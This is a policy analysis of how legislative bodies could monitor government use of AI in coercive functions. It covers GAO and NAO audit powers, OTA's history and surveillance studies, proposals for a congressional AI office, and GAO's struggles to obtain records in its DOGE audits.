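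Two other 2026 reviews, neither about AI, show that the GAO is willing to audit immigration enforcement while it is politically sensitive. One examined a large new detention camp in Texas. ICE held people there without first doing the inspection its own policy required, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. The other review covered body cameras. *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS accepted six of the GAO's seven recommendations. DHS rejected the recommendation that ICE add further controls, such as cameras that switch on automatically. It cited privacy, according to Walker (2026) in *ICE says no to automatic body-cams*.

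### Whether auditors may examine power

A critic could accept all of this and still object that auditors mostly study cost, purchasing and management. The facial recognition reviews are exceptions, and even they were about tracking, training and privacy policies. On this view, an audit office might report that a surveillance system was late and over budget without mentioning that a president was using it against political opponents.

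US law does not require auditors to keep to such narrow subjects. Section 712 of title 31 of the US Code requires the Comptroller General to investigate all matters related to the receipt, spending and use of public money. Section 717 provides for evaluating the results of any programme or activity the government carries out under existing law. The Comptroller General can start such an evaluation without being asked, and must carry one out if either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction requests it. Neither section excludes questions about who controls a system or who could refuse to use it.

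The GAO therefore largely studies what members of Congress ask it to study. It audited purchasing because Peters and Tillis asked about purchasing. A committee could instead ask which law enforcement decisions now depend on AI, and which officials could stop those decisions. The GAO could also study this without being asked, but the vast majority of its work answers requests and mandates, so monitoring that depended on the remainder would probably not produce frequent reports.

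British law is narrower. Section 6 of the National Audit Act 1983 lets the Comptroller and Auditor General examine how economically, efficiently and effectively public bodies use their resources, but not question the merits of their policy objectives. Suppose the Home Office decided that police should scan crowds with facial recognition. The NAO could not question that aim, but it could report that the department did not know how often the system made mistakes, or had never carried out a promised review. Local police forces have their own auditors, so the NAO would mainly examine the Home Office's role.

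The restriction matters most when the policy is to shift power. If a department replaces officials with AI to save money, the NAO can examine whether it saved the money and whether the promised safeguards exist. It would have trouble saying that the officials were worth keeping because they could refuse an order, unless Parliament or the department had made preserving that ability an objective. Parliament could remove much of the difficulty by legally requiring departments to keep certain human approvals, because the NAO would then only have to check whether they had complied.

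The NAO can also monitor government AI through its financial audits. Each year it certifies more than 400 sets of accounts, and for most of them the Comptroller and Auditor General gives an opinion on whether the money was spent as Parliament intended. A department that paid for an AI system it had no authority to run could lose its clean opinion, whatever the merits of the policy.

American auditors face a different difficulty because the executive writes many of the criteria they apply. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the AI policy DHS issued in October 2026 allows its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it, including the bans on particular uses. A DHS office with a waiver could therefore break one of these rules and still be in compliance. But OMB's government-wide rules for high-impact AI require a written risk assessment for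 each waiver, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary, as GAO described in 2025. An auditor could collect every waiver and compare the reasons given with how officers use the system.

The GAO can also criticise the rules themselves. In 2026 it reported that OMB's AI guidance did not fully address privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. The GAO can recommend that Congress change the law, and it can measure agencies against its own framework, which they have no duty to follow.

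Habit may restrict both offices more than law does. Each reports every year how much money its work saved or gained. The National Audit Office claimed £24 of financial impact for every pound it spent, above its target of £15, and the GAO claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits. The GAO also counts non-financial improvements, and it recorded 1,295 in fiscal 2025. But an audit showing that a police force had lost its last independent sign-off would add nothing to the financial total, and an office under pressure to justify its budget might prefer to look for waste. A legislature that wants auditors to monitor power should probably assign them the task in writing and fund it.

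The table compares the five things a monitor needs to track with what auditors could lawfully examine now. It does not cover whether agencies would hand over the records.

| What a monitor needs to know | What an auditor could do now | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which coercive functions use AI | Compare public inventories with internal lists, contracts and spending | In the UK, any view on whether the aim is a good one |
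| Who controls each system | Collect delegations of authority and contract terms, and check who can change the instructions | An agreed rule on how many people must approve a grave action |
| What logs exist | Examine the logs and the rules for keeping them, and report the gaps | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Which human checks have gone | Compare posts, sign-offs and workloads before and after automation | A baseline, if the agency never made one |
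| Who outside the executive can see the system | List what agencies told legislators, courts and the public, and which exemptions they used | Details too secret for a public report |

Logs may be the weakest point. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their AI use.

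Comparing human checks before and after automation would be the newest work for both offices. None of the audits described here attempted it, although auditors following the GAO's framework already collect much of the evidence. It is also the most urgent work, because the baseline disappears as posts close and the people who held them leave. A congressional committee with jurisdiction could request it in its next letter to the GAO. In Britain the Comptroller and Auditor General could begin without a request, as long as the examination was about how departments had managed the change.

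## The case for a technology office that belongs to the legislature

An audit usually starts after an agency has bought a system. By then the agency has trained its staff and perhaps cut the jobs the system replaced, so the findings may come too late to change much. Supporters of a legislative technology office want the legislature to employ its own scientists and engineers, who could examine a system while officials are still planning it and keep examining it once it is in use.

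The Federation of American Scientists argues in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that a technology office would fill a gap in Congress because it would have time to look ahead. According to the Federation, the GAO mainly evaluates programmes that are already running, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a research staff within the Library of Congress, has to give quick answers on every subject before Congress.

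*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) adds a reason specific to AI. It argues that building an AI system involves too many design choices for Congress to foresee them all and write a rule for each. Judging one particular system is much easier. A committee could read the system's test results, ask who may operate it and probe how it behaves where the law is unclear, much as senators question a nominee about past conduct. But the committee would need people who could tell a good test from a bad one.

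O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully get, such as purchased data, street camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whom to recommend for prosecution. A government could use it to investigate opponents and ignore allies, and defendants would struggle to prove that prosecutors had singled them out. Before launch, an engineer working for Congress could ask whether officials can tell the system whom to look at, and whether anyone outside the agency would see that instruction.

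Early review would also let the office record the baseline needed for monitoring while the people whose work the system will take over are still in their jobs.

Legislative audit offices and technology offices differ less than their supporters suggest. The GAO counts AI uses that agencies are still planning, and it has had a science and technology team since 2019. Its statute doesn't require it to wait for a system to fail. The argument for a separate technology office therefore depends mostly on auditors' habits and what legislators ask of them.

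### How OTA worked

Congress has run an office like this before. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces OTA to a decade of complaints that legislators relied on the executive for scientific advice. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, writes that many people saw its creation as part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon.

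The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave control of the Office of Technology Assessment to a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The director was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so neither party could issue a subpoena alone if all twelve members voted.

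A committee chair could ask for a study on the chair's own initiative or at the request of the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) or a majority of the committee. The board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. An ordinary member of Congress had no right to request one.

Outsiders played a large part in OTA's work. The Comptroller General, the head of CRS and ten experts from outside Congress sat on an advisory council that could review OTA's findings if the board asked. Individual studies could also have panels. For its 1985 study of electronic surveillance, OTA chose 20 panel members, among them a retired IBM employee, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several professors. It also held a workshop where officials from the FBI, the Customs Service and Army counterintelligence met critics of surveillance,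 including Morton Halperin of the ACLU. Justice Department officials reviewed a draft, but OTA took sole responsibility for the final text, so the executive could correct mistakes without having a veto.

OTA was small for what it produced. From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143 employees, although it also used many contractors. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Over its life it produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

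A full OTA assessment generally took 18 months to two years. That is no faster than the GAO's recent audit of AI purchases, so slow audits are not a clear reason to prefer an office like the old OTA. Critics also complained that some OTA reports arrived after Congress had decided. OTA tried to compensate with briefings, testimony and informal discussions while a study was under way.

OTA's assessments set out options for Congress and the likely effects of each, but did not recommend one. This suited a body that served both parties. Unlike GAO, however, OTA gave agencies no recommendations to accept or reject, so it could warn Congress about a surveillance system but had no comparable way to press the agency that ran it.

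Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 during a drive to shrink government, but it never repealed the 1972 Act. It could restart the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board and advisory council. However, the Act forbids OTA to operate "any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". It is unclear whether a room of computers for testing AI models counts as a test facility, since the question did not arise in 1995. OTA could contract the testing to a university, which the Act allows, but that would be awkward if the system were secret. It would be simpler for Congress to amend the clause.

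### Two studies of federal surveillance

OTA is best known for its work on topics like missile defence, energy and health. It also studied how the executive branch monitored Americans, at the request of the congressional committees responsible for civil liberties and government operations.

The Office of Technology Assessment sent a data request to the major parts of all 13 cabinet-level agencies and to 20 independent agencies for *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985). Of the 142 agency components that answered, 35 used surveillance technology or planned to. Closed-circuit television was the most common kind, reported by 29 components. Six reported monitoring or intercepting electronic mail, or planning to, and four reported the same for satellite communications.

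OTA also asked about databases. Thirty-six components used computerised records for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence. They reported 85 systems with about 288 million records on 114 million people, though OTA could not tell how many people had several records. When OTA asked how complete and accurate the records were, none of the 85 operators supplied figures, and most did not keep any.

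The study then examined how the law covered these technologies. Congress had written the main wiretapping statute in 1968, when electronic surveillance mostly meant telephone taps and hidden microphones. OTA identified five points at which someone could intercept an email, from the sender's terminal to the email company's files, and found that the law offered little or no protection at most of them. Calls on cellular and cordless phones also lacked clear legal protection.

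OTA told Congress that it could leave the matter to the courts and the agencies, but said this would prolong the confusion. Congress could instead extend the 1968 statute to the new technologies, or create a board to oversee standards for surveillance databases. OTA also raised the possibility of requiring congressional approval for each federal use of a database for surveillance, which is close to what O'Keefe now proposes for AI.

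The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) covered technology that was less dramatic but affected more people. Agencies had begun to compare whole sets of records by computer, for example checking federal personnel files for employees who had defaulted on student loans. They also checked benefit applications against outside sources and built computer profiles of the kinds of people they wanted to investigate. Congress had written the Privacy Act of 1974 on the assumption that agencies handled records one at a time and that people could find out how an agency used theirs. OTA concluded that the new technology had eroded the Act's protections and was quickly creating "a de facto national database" on most Americans.

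OMB was supposed to oversee agencies' compliance with the Privacy Act. OTA found that no one in the government, including OMB, regularly collected the information needed for that oversight, so OTA ran its own survey. Only about 13% of the record systems had quality audits. Of the 37 agencies that answered a question about computer matching, three had weighed costs and benefits beforehand. Of 100 agency components asked about staff for Privacy Act work, 33 had the equivalent of less than one full-time employee and 34 had one.

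OTA's most relevant finding for a monitor of power was that programme officials were choosing which financial, health or lifestyle information to use, often without the knowledge of their agency's own privacy officers, OMB or Congress. Some of this was not new, as the GAO had criticised OMB's oversight in 1978. OTA added a survey of how agencies were using the latest computers and an explanation of why a law written 12 years earlier no longer restrained them.

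The two studies show that a legislative technology office can examine the executive's coercive powers and publish unwelcome findings. They are weaker evidence that it can monitor those powers continuously. OTA called its 1986 survey a one-time exercise, and both studies relied heavily on what agencies reported about themselves. The 1985 data request also left out the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, because OTA kept that study unclassified.

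The Office of Technology Assessment continued its surveillance work with a companion study, published in February 1986, on the management, security and congressional oversight of federal computing. In 1995, its last year, it published *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age*, about a new law requiring telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. By returning to the subject over a decade, the office came closer to monitoring than it did with either survey alone.

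### O'Keefe's office for government AI

O'Keefe thinks Congress needs a new organisation devoted to AI, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO. It would mainly examine the AI systems that the executive wants to use in its most easily abused functions, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. Under O'Keefe's wider scheme, a president would need Congress's approval for each such system.

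OTA had one staff that served both parties. CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff for less contentious work. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would have strong protection. O'Keefe hopes that each party would then have advice it trusted, and that a core of experts would stay when control of Congress changed. Separate staffs would also help with monitoring, because the minority's engineers could examine a surveillance system even if the president's party controlled Congress and preferred not to. But the two staffs might interpret the same test results in opposite ways, and most legislators could not tell which was right.

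CAIRO would employ people with security clearances and have secure computers for assessing classified systems. Members of Congress could try a prototype there. The staff would examine the whole system, including how its developers built it, as well as what the underlying model can do. An agency could put a well-tested commercial model into a system with dangerous instructions, and tests of the model alone would miss them.

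O'Keefe thinks the separation of powers makes it unwise for Congress to depend on information from executive bodies such as CAISI and USAi, a government platform that supplies AI tools to agencies. Congress would be judging the president's systems based on information from people who work for the president, so O'Keefe wants a body that Congress "alone controls and can trust". The *Slaughter* ruling, issued a month after the article, strengthens this argument.

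CAIRO would still depend partly on the executive. Its staff might run some tests, but O'Keefe expects them to rely heavily on evaluations by outside groups and by the executive itself. They would have to check whether those evaluations were sound, including whether an agency had chosen easy tests.

CAIRO's access to information would also depend on the approval requirement. A president who needs Congress's approval has a strong reason to provide a technical description, test results and a list of authorised users. Without that requirement, an agency could decide that it had nothing to gain by cooperating, and the article does not give CAIRO a right to demand records. A proposal to create the office alone would have to add that right.

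### Rebuilding OTA or expanding the GAO's team

Recent efforts in Congress have mostly aimed to bring back OTA. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from Ralph Nader's Center for Study of Responsive Law (CSRL), reports that members have introduced bills to restore its funding in nearly every Congress since 2001. The House approved $6 million for fiscal 2020, but the Senate removed it. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026 "to begin rebuilding the office".

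Support in the House had shrunk and become more partisan by then. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in 2019 to rename and update OTA, and got 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. By the 2023–24 Congress he had 11, all Democrats, as Duffany (2025) recounts in *Bring back the OTA*. The Senate version had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis, who also requested the GAO's audit of AI purchases.

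The campaign revived in autumn 2026. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, both argued for rebuilding. In late October, Takano introduced H.R. 10946 with three other Democrats and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

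The bill would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks, in response to the old complaint that OTA was too slow. Two weeks may be enough to explain how facial recognition works or what a vendor's claim means, but it is not enough to examine a system that an agency has not described. The Federation of American Scientists also expects the office to produce longer assessments, which would matter more to a monitor.

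The office could keep its knowledge current by taking on scientists and engineers for up to a year, on leave from universities, research groups or industry. But an engineer who will soon return to a company that sells AI to the army is a poor choice to examine the army's AI, so an office that monitors government AI would need rules about who may examine which systems.

The bill specifies no funding. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts OTA's final annual cost at $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money. It also reports an estimate from Zach Graves, who has long written about OTA, that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. The last request, for $6 million, would therefore pay to start an office but could not support one that examined military, intelligence and police systems every year.

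Obernolte's other legislation suggests that a legislator can support both an executive AI institute and separate advisers for Congress. In June a House committee advanced his bill to put CAISI, which tests commercial models for the government, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The GAO believes it already does much of OTA's old job. It formed its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team in 2019, and by September 2025 it had published close to 40 technology assessments since then, along with short explainers, including one on AI agents. The GAO's chief scientist told Duffany that the agency could meet almost any congressional need in science and technology. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement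 for OTA.

Because the team is part of the GAO, fights about the agency's auditors can also affect it. In 2025 a House spending bill proposed to cut the GAO's budget by 49%, and the Comptroller General warned that the resulting staff losses would force him to cut back the agency's science and technology work. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute argues that Congress should give technology assessment its own line in the budget.

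The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would go part of the way. It would write STAA into law for ten years and authorise $13.4 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Comptroller General would appoint the director after consulting committees, and would have to give the staff "complete research independence". The GAO would list the team as a separate item in its budget request. Staff would help committees and individual members assess technology proposals from the president or an agency, and could give classified briefings.

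The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, has a second, more modest draft. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a renewable five-year term. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. Either chamber could remove the adviser by a simple resolution, so the post would be much less secure than the Comptroller General's. The commission's fact sheet describes the office as a hub that would direct questions to the right experts and do its own research only when a question fell outside everyone else's remit.

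Neither draft had a sponsor in July 2026, when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology listed the STAA bill and the adviser draft as available for introduction in both chambers. The commission presents them on its *Legislative Drafts* page as discussion drafts that others can use as a starting point.

The table compares these designs with the original OTA on two points that matter for monitoring.

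| Office | Who can ask it for work | How it would get information from agencies |
|---|---|---|
| OTA under the 1972 Act | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Agencies must provide it on request, and the board can issue subpoenas |
| CAIRO | The majority and minority parties, each through its own staff | The president supplies it when seeking approval for a system |
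| STAA under the Tech FUTURES draft | Any committee or member | The draft adds no right of its own, so the team would rely on the GAO's |
| Science adviser under the Tech CONNECT draft | Any committee or member | Agencies must disclose it on request unless a law prohibits this, but the draft has no penalty for refusing |

Even with money and legal powers, these offices would still depend on legislators' interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new OTA should become the first place members take their questions. That is sensible for an advisory office, but a monitor has to investigate even when no member has asked it to. The 1972 Act came closest to allowing this, because it let the director propose a study to the board. A monitoring statute could go further and require an annual report on AI in coercive agencies.

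### Parliamentary offices in London and Berlin

European parliaments kept their technology offices, and these are the nearest working examples. POST, founded in 1989, serves both Houses of the UK Parliament. Fourteen MPs and peers, roughly in proportion to party strength, sit on its board with outside scientists and parliamentary officials. The board approves the subjects of POST's main briefings, drawing partly on the office's own scanning for issues likely to matter to Parliament soon.

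POST has a small permanent staff of science advisers. They supervise doctoral students on short fellowships, who write many of the briefings. A typical briefing is about four pages long and draws on published research and interviews with people in government, universities, companies and campaign groups. Outside experts check it before publication. Like OTA, POST does not tell members what to decide.

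POST's work on AI has touched on the state's powers. In 2021 it published a short article on AI in policing and security, and in January 2024 a briefing on AI's policy implications that covered both public and private uses. An MP can learn from such work what to worry about when the Home Office buys a facial recognition system, but not what the Home Office has bought.

Germany's counterpart is the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), which dates from 1990. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, contracts the work to an institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology instead of employing the researchers directly. This keeps them at some distance from party politics. The Bundestag's research committee oversees TAB through a group with a member from each parliamentary party, and other committees can propose subjects. The group normally seeks agreement among all the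 parties, including the opposition.

TAB writes longer studies than POST and commissions reports from outside specialists. It has also worked quickly. Transformer notes that Germany had a parliamentary study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. In 2020 TAB published a long study of autonomous weapons and a paper on discrimination by algorithms that covered automated recognition of people. A monitor of government AI would cover similar subjects, but TAB studies technologies and their likely effects and does not inspect the systems of the German army or police.

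Both offices have outlasted many changes of government, perhaps partly because they rarely threaten anyone. A minister has little to fear from a summary of the research on facial recognition, but might fear an office that asked for the error rates of the ministry's own cameras. The two offices' survival is therefore limited evidence about whether a monitor would last.

### Reading what others publish

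The main objection to using a technology office as a monitor is that such offices summarise published evidence and cannot make an agency disclose anything. This is largely true of POST and TAB. Officials may agree to an interview, but they decide what to tell the interviewer, and neither office has a power like the NAO's to demand a department's documents. If a British police force were testing a system in secret, POST would probably not find out until the press reported it.

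The objection is mostly wrong legally when applied to OTA. The 1972 Act requires executive agencies to give the office information and technical help when it asks, and its board can issue subpoenas, a stronger power than any POST has. OTA also produced new evidence. For its two studies, it asked agencies about their surveillance technologies and record systems, which nobody had counted before.

Even so, the 85 database operators who supplied no accuracy figures are a warning that a legal right to information does not help much when the agency has never collected it. The problem is more serious with AI, because an agency decides before launch what its system will log. A technology office that reviews the plans early could tell Congress which logs to require, and an auditor could later examine them. The 1972 Act already encouraged this kind of cooperation by directing the GAO to provide services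 to OTA.

An engineer can also learn more from published evidence than most legislators can. Suppose an agency discloses that an AI tool extracts addresses from warrants. A legislator may think of the tool as a filing system, but an engineer might recognise that the same model could rank the people in those warrants by their political views if someone changed its instructions. The engineer could then suggest that a committee ask who can change those instructions. A public document would be enough to prompt the question, though the agency would still have to answer it.

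If Congress revises the 1972 Act, it should keep OTA's right to information and the board's subpoena power, and state that both cover AI systems. In Britain, the simplest change would be for POST to work with select committees, which can formally call for papers. POST's advisers could identify the test results or operating instructions that a committee needs and help its members understand them. The committee would have to make the demand itself and decide what to do if a minister refused.

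## Whether an audit office can get the records it asks for

The GAO and the NAO each have their own power to access an agency's files, so they don't need a committee to demand them. Dealing with an agency that refuses is harder, and the biggest test of this in recent years has been the GAO's attempts to audit DOGE, the cost-cutting office of 2025.

### How the GAO can demand a record

Section 716 of title 31, printed in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, requires every agency to give the Comptroller General the information the office needs about its duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances. Usually an auditor asks and officials hand the material over. If they don't do so within a reasonable time, the law provides a formal procedure:

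1. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, giving the legal authority for the request and the reason for it.
2. The head of the agency has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If the GAO still has not seen the record after those 20 days, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency and Congress.
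4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt.

A lawsuit could begin about six weeks after the formal letter, but each step is optional for the Comptroller General, and the judge has no deadline.

Section 716 also bars the GAO from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another statute specifically keeps from it. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying, within 20 days of the Comptroller General's report, that the record falls under the freedom of information exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government".

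A certification could block access to much of what a monitor of government AI would want to see. Officials might describe the instructions they gave a policing system as law enforcement records, and their discussions of what it should do as internal deliberations. The requirement of substantial harm is harder to meet, and the president or budget director must personally sign the certification and give Congress a complete explanation. These personal duties make certifying politically awkward, but section 716 provides no procedure for challenging a certification.

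### Walker v. Cheney and the 2017 law

The GAO first sued under this procedure in February 2002, when Comptroller General David Walker sought records from an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Two Democratic ranking members in the House had asked the GAO to find out who the task force had met with, and Cheney had refused to supply the records.

Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December. A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which roughly means an injury that the court could put right. Bates held that Walker had no "personal, concrete and particularized injury", according to Government Executive's *Judge dismisses GAO lawsuit against Cheney task force* (2002), and wrote that no court had ever granted what Walker was asking for. Bates also stressed that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the lawsuit. The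 GAO did not appeal.

The judge never decided whether Cheney had to hand over the records. But an agency that expects the GAO to lose on standing has less reason to settle. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the ruling could significantly limit the GAO's leverage.

Critics thought Judge Bates's reasoning would also bar lawsuits that are clearly allowed. *Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, a critique from the House oversight committee's website, points out that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), like the Comptroller General, has only an institutional interest in enforcing the law, yet nobody doubts that the EPA can sue. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the EPA belongs to the executive, which has the constitutional job of enforcing the law, while the Comptroller General works for Congress. Bates saw the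 case as a dispute between two branches of government, which judges have traditionally been reluctant to settle.

Congress eventually responded with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017). It added a paragraph to section 716 that authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records the office needs, "including through the bringing of civil actions", and requires courts to recognise that authority until Congress repeals it.

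The 2017 wording resolves Bates's objection that Congress had not authorised the lawsuit. It may not resolve the rest of his reasoning, because the Constitution requires an injury and Congress cannot remove that requirement by statute. The GAO would probably have a better chance if a committee had already subpoenaed the same records. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that a House committee had standing to enforce its own subpoena against a former White House counsel. No court has clearly tested the 2017 wording, so neither the GAO nor an agency that refuses its request can be sure who would win.

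### What the GAO could learn about DOGE

An executive order of 20 January 2025 required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records, software and computer systems. In March 2025 the GAO began auditing how DOGE's people used that access. The audits were not about AI, but a monitor of government AI would have to answer much the same questions about a small group with wide access: who could get into a system, what they could do there and whom they answered to.

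The clearest result came from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) covers two DOGE staff on loan to the board from 16 April to 25 July 2025. They requested access to all seven of the board's personnel systems and were approved for two, but they never collected the laptops they needed. The auditors read the sign-in logs for the two accounts and found no sign-ins, so they could report that neither person had entered the systems.

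That finding is solid but narrow. A member of the board's IT staff had told Congress that DOGE people arrived in March 2025 and unlawfully accessed the board's case files. The GAO did not examine anything before 16 April because the board's inspector general was already investigating that allegation. The board also deleted the two accounts in August 2025, so the auditors could not confirm how much access it had given those accounts.

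A second report published the same day under the same main title, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covers the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. The auditors compared the tickets requesting access with the accounts they saw in the live systems. They also studied activity logs and the bureau's forensic analysis of a DOGE employee's laptop. From this evidence they worked out that the employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau had also mistakenly let him create, change and delete data in one of them for a time. The auditors found no sign that he had changed anything, but he had sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval.

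The Treasury's inspector general also reported improper access by DOGE employees, according to a July letter from senators to the Treasury secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

The GAO learned much less about who worked for DOGE. For its report *DOGE* (2026), published in August, it asked the Executive Office of the President and 25 agencies about DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office between January 2025 and January 2026. It identified 206 people, partly from court filings and public statements, but could not tell which part of the Executive Office 33 of them had worked in.

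Nine agencies supplied information about training or financial disclosures for 64 people. Of these, 49 had completed ethics training, 18 had completed training on keeping records, and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Six agencies replied that they had nobody who fitted the description. By the GAO's cut-off date of 23 July, ten others had not supplied the requested information. One of them, the Department of Homeland Security, sent documents the next day in response to a January request.

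The president's office answered some questions but gave the GAO's auditors no training records, disclosures or interviews. Its officials said DOGE staff received the same training as their colleagues. This may be true, but the GAO had no way to check. The GAO also sent Elon Musk two letters through Tesla. Someone signed for both, but Musk did not reply.

The administration maintains that the part of DOGE in the president's office keeps its records under the Presidential Records Act, which puts a sitting president in charge of them. National Archives officials told the GAO that they have no formal role in managing those records unless the president proposes to dispose of some. The logs of an AI system run from the White House might fall under the same act, and a monitor could then find them harder to get than an ordinary department's.

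The most recent audit, GAO's *DOGE* (2026), came out on 29 September after 18 months of work at six agencies. Four of the agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems that held personal information, among other things. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond when GAO asked which systems DOGE could use.

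Only three of the six agencies supplied anything on whether DOGE had followed their security rules, and what they sent was incomplete. The public summary of GAO's *DOGE* gives examples. The Department of Education provided signed rules of behaviour for five of its six DOGE team members and did not answer repeated requests for the sixth member's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) showed that four team members had finished their security training but gave no evidence that the rest had.

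### Why two audits succeeded

At the labour board and the Treasury, auditors saw logs generated by the systems, which can show that nobody signed in. At the six agencies in the September audit, they relied mostly on what officials chose to describe, and an official's letter saying that nobody signed in does not prove it.

That explains how the GAO reached its findings, but not why two agencies let it see the logs. The labour board's decision was easy because the logs cleared it for the dates in question. The task was also small, with two people and seven systems. Both reasons apply less well to the Treasury, which runs some of the government's most sensitive systems and did badly in the audit, having fully put in place only five of the 14 security controls that the GAO assessed.

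Lawsuits did not make an audit impossible either. The GAO used as evidence the sworn statements that officials had already given in court about DOGE's access to Treasury systems. The remaining explanation for the uneven access is that some agency heads cooperated and others did not. They all had the same legal duty, so a monitor of government AI could expect similarly uneven access.

### The reasons agencies gave

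*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports most of the reasons agencies gave for withholding records in the September audit. Emails quoted in The Washington Post's *Agencies won't hand over records for an investigation* show that the health department gave a related reason in a separate DOGE audit. The table compares these responses with the statute.

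| Response to the GAO | Which agency | What section 716 provides |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking member had asked for the audit | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Access depends on the Comptroller General's duties, and the section does not mention requesters |
| Lawsuits were pending, or the information was sensitive | CFPB, Education, Securities and Exchange Commission; the health department cited litigation | No exception for litigation, and the GAO must keep records as confidential as the agency does |
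| The requests were an undue burden | CFPB | No exception for burden |
| No answer about which systems DOGE could use | Small Business Administration, Veterans Affairs | After a formal letter, the agency head has 20 days to describe what is missing and explain why |

The concern about lawsuits is the most understandable. The health department had supplied many documents but refused to provide screenshots or a routine walk-through of its systems. Its lawyers worried that the GAO might receive something different from what the department had given in court, which any careful lawyer would want to avoid. But if the department's systems might not match its account of them, an auditor has more reason to examine them.

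Sensitivity is a weaker reason to withhold records. GAO staff face the same penalties as agency employees if they leak a record, and GAO told the agencies that it had routinely obtained such information before. Section 716 does not let anyone withhold information from Congress, so an agency could object that the confidentiality is incomplete. But Congress wrote the law that way, and an agency has no right to make its own exception.

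*Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two of the six agencies challenged the GAO's authority. NOAA's general counsel told the GAO that the GAO lacked the statutory authority to carry out an audit for a ranking member. This argument matters most for a monitor because it would exclude the minority party, which has the strongest motive to investigate. Staff on three House committees told The Washington Post that other agencies had also objected because Democrats, not Republican chairs, had made the requests.

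Section 717 lets a house of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction require an evaluation, but it does not mention ranking members, so NOAA is right that a ranking member cannot force the GAO to do an audit. The Comptroller General can still accept a ranking member's suggestion and do the audit on the GAO's own initiative, with the same right to records.

The labour board's example also undermines NOAA's position. Four ranking members and three other Democrats asked for the audit of the board, and the board still gave the auditors access to its logs.

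The GAO could make this argument harder to use. It typically says in its reports that members of Congress asked for the work, which lets an agency raise the question of who those members were. A formal letter under section 716 must already state the authority for the request, and the Comptroller General could cite the power to begin an evaluation without being asked. Congress could also add ranking members to section 717, though a president who benefits from the current wording might veto the change.

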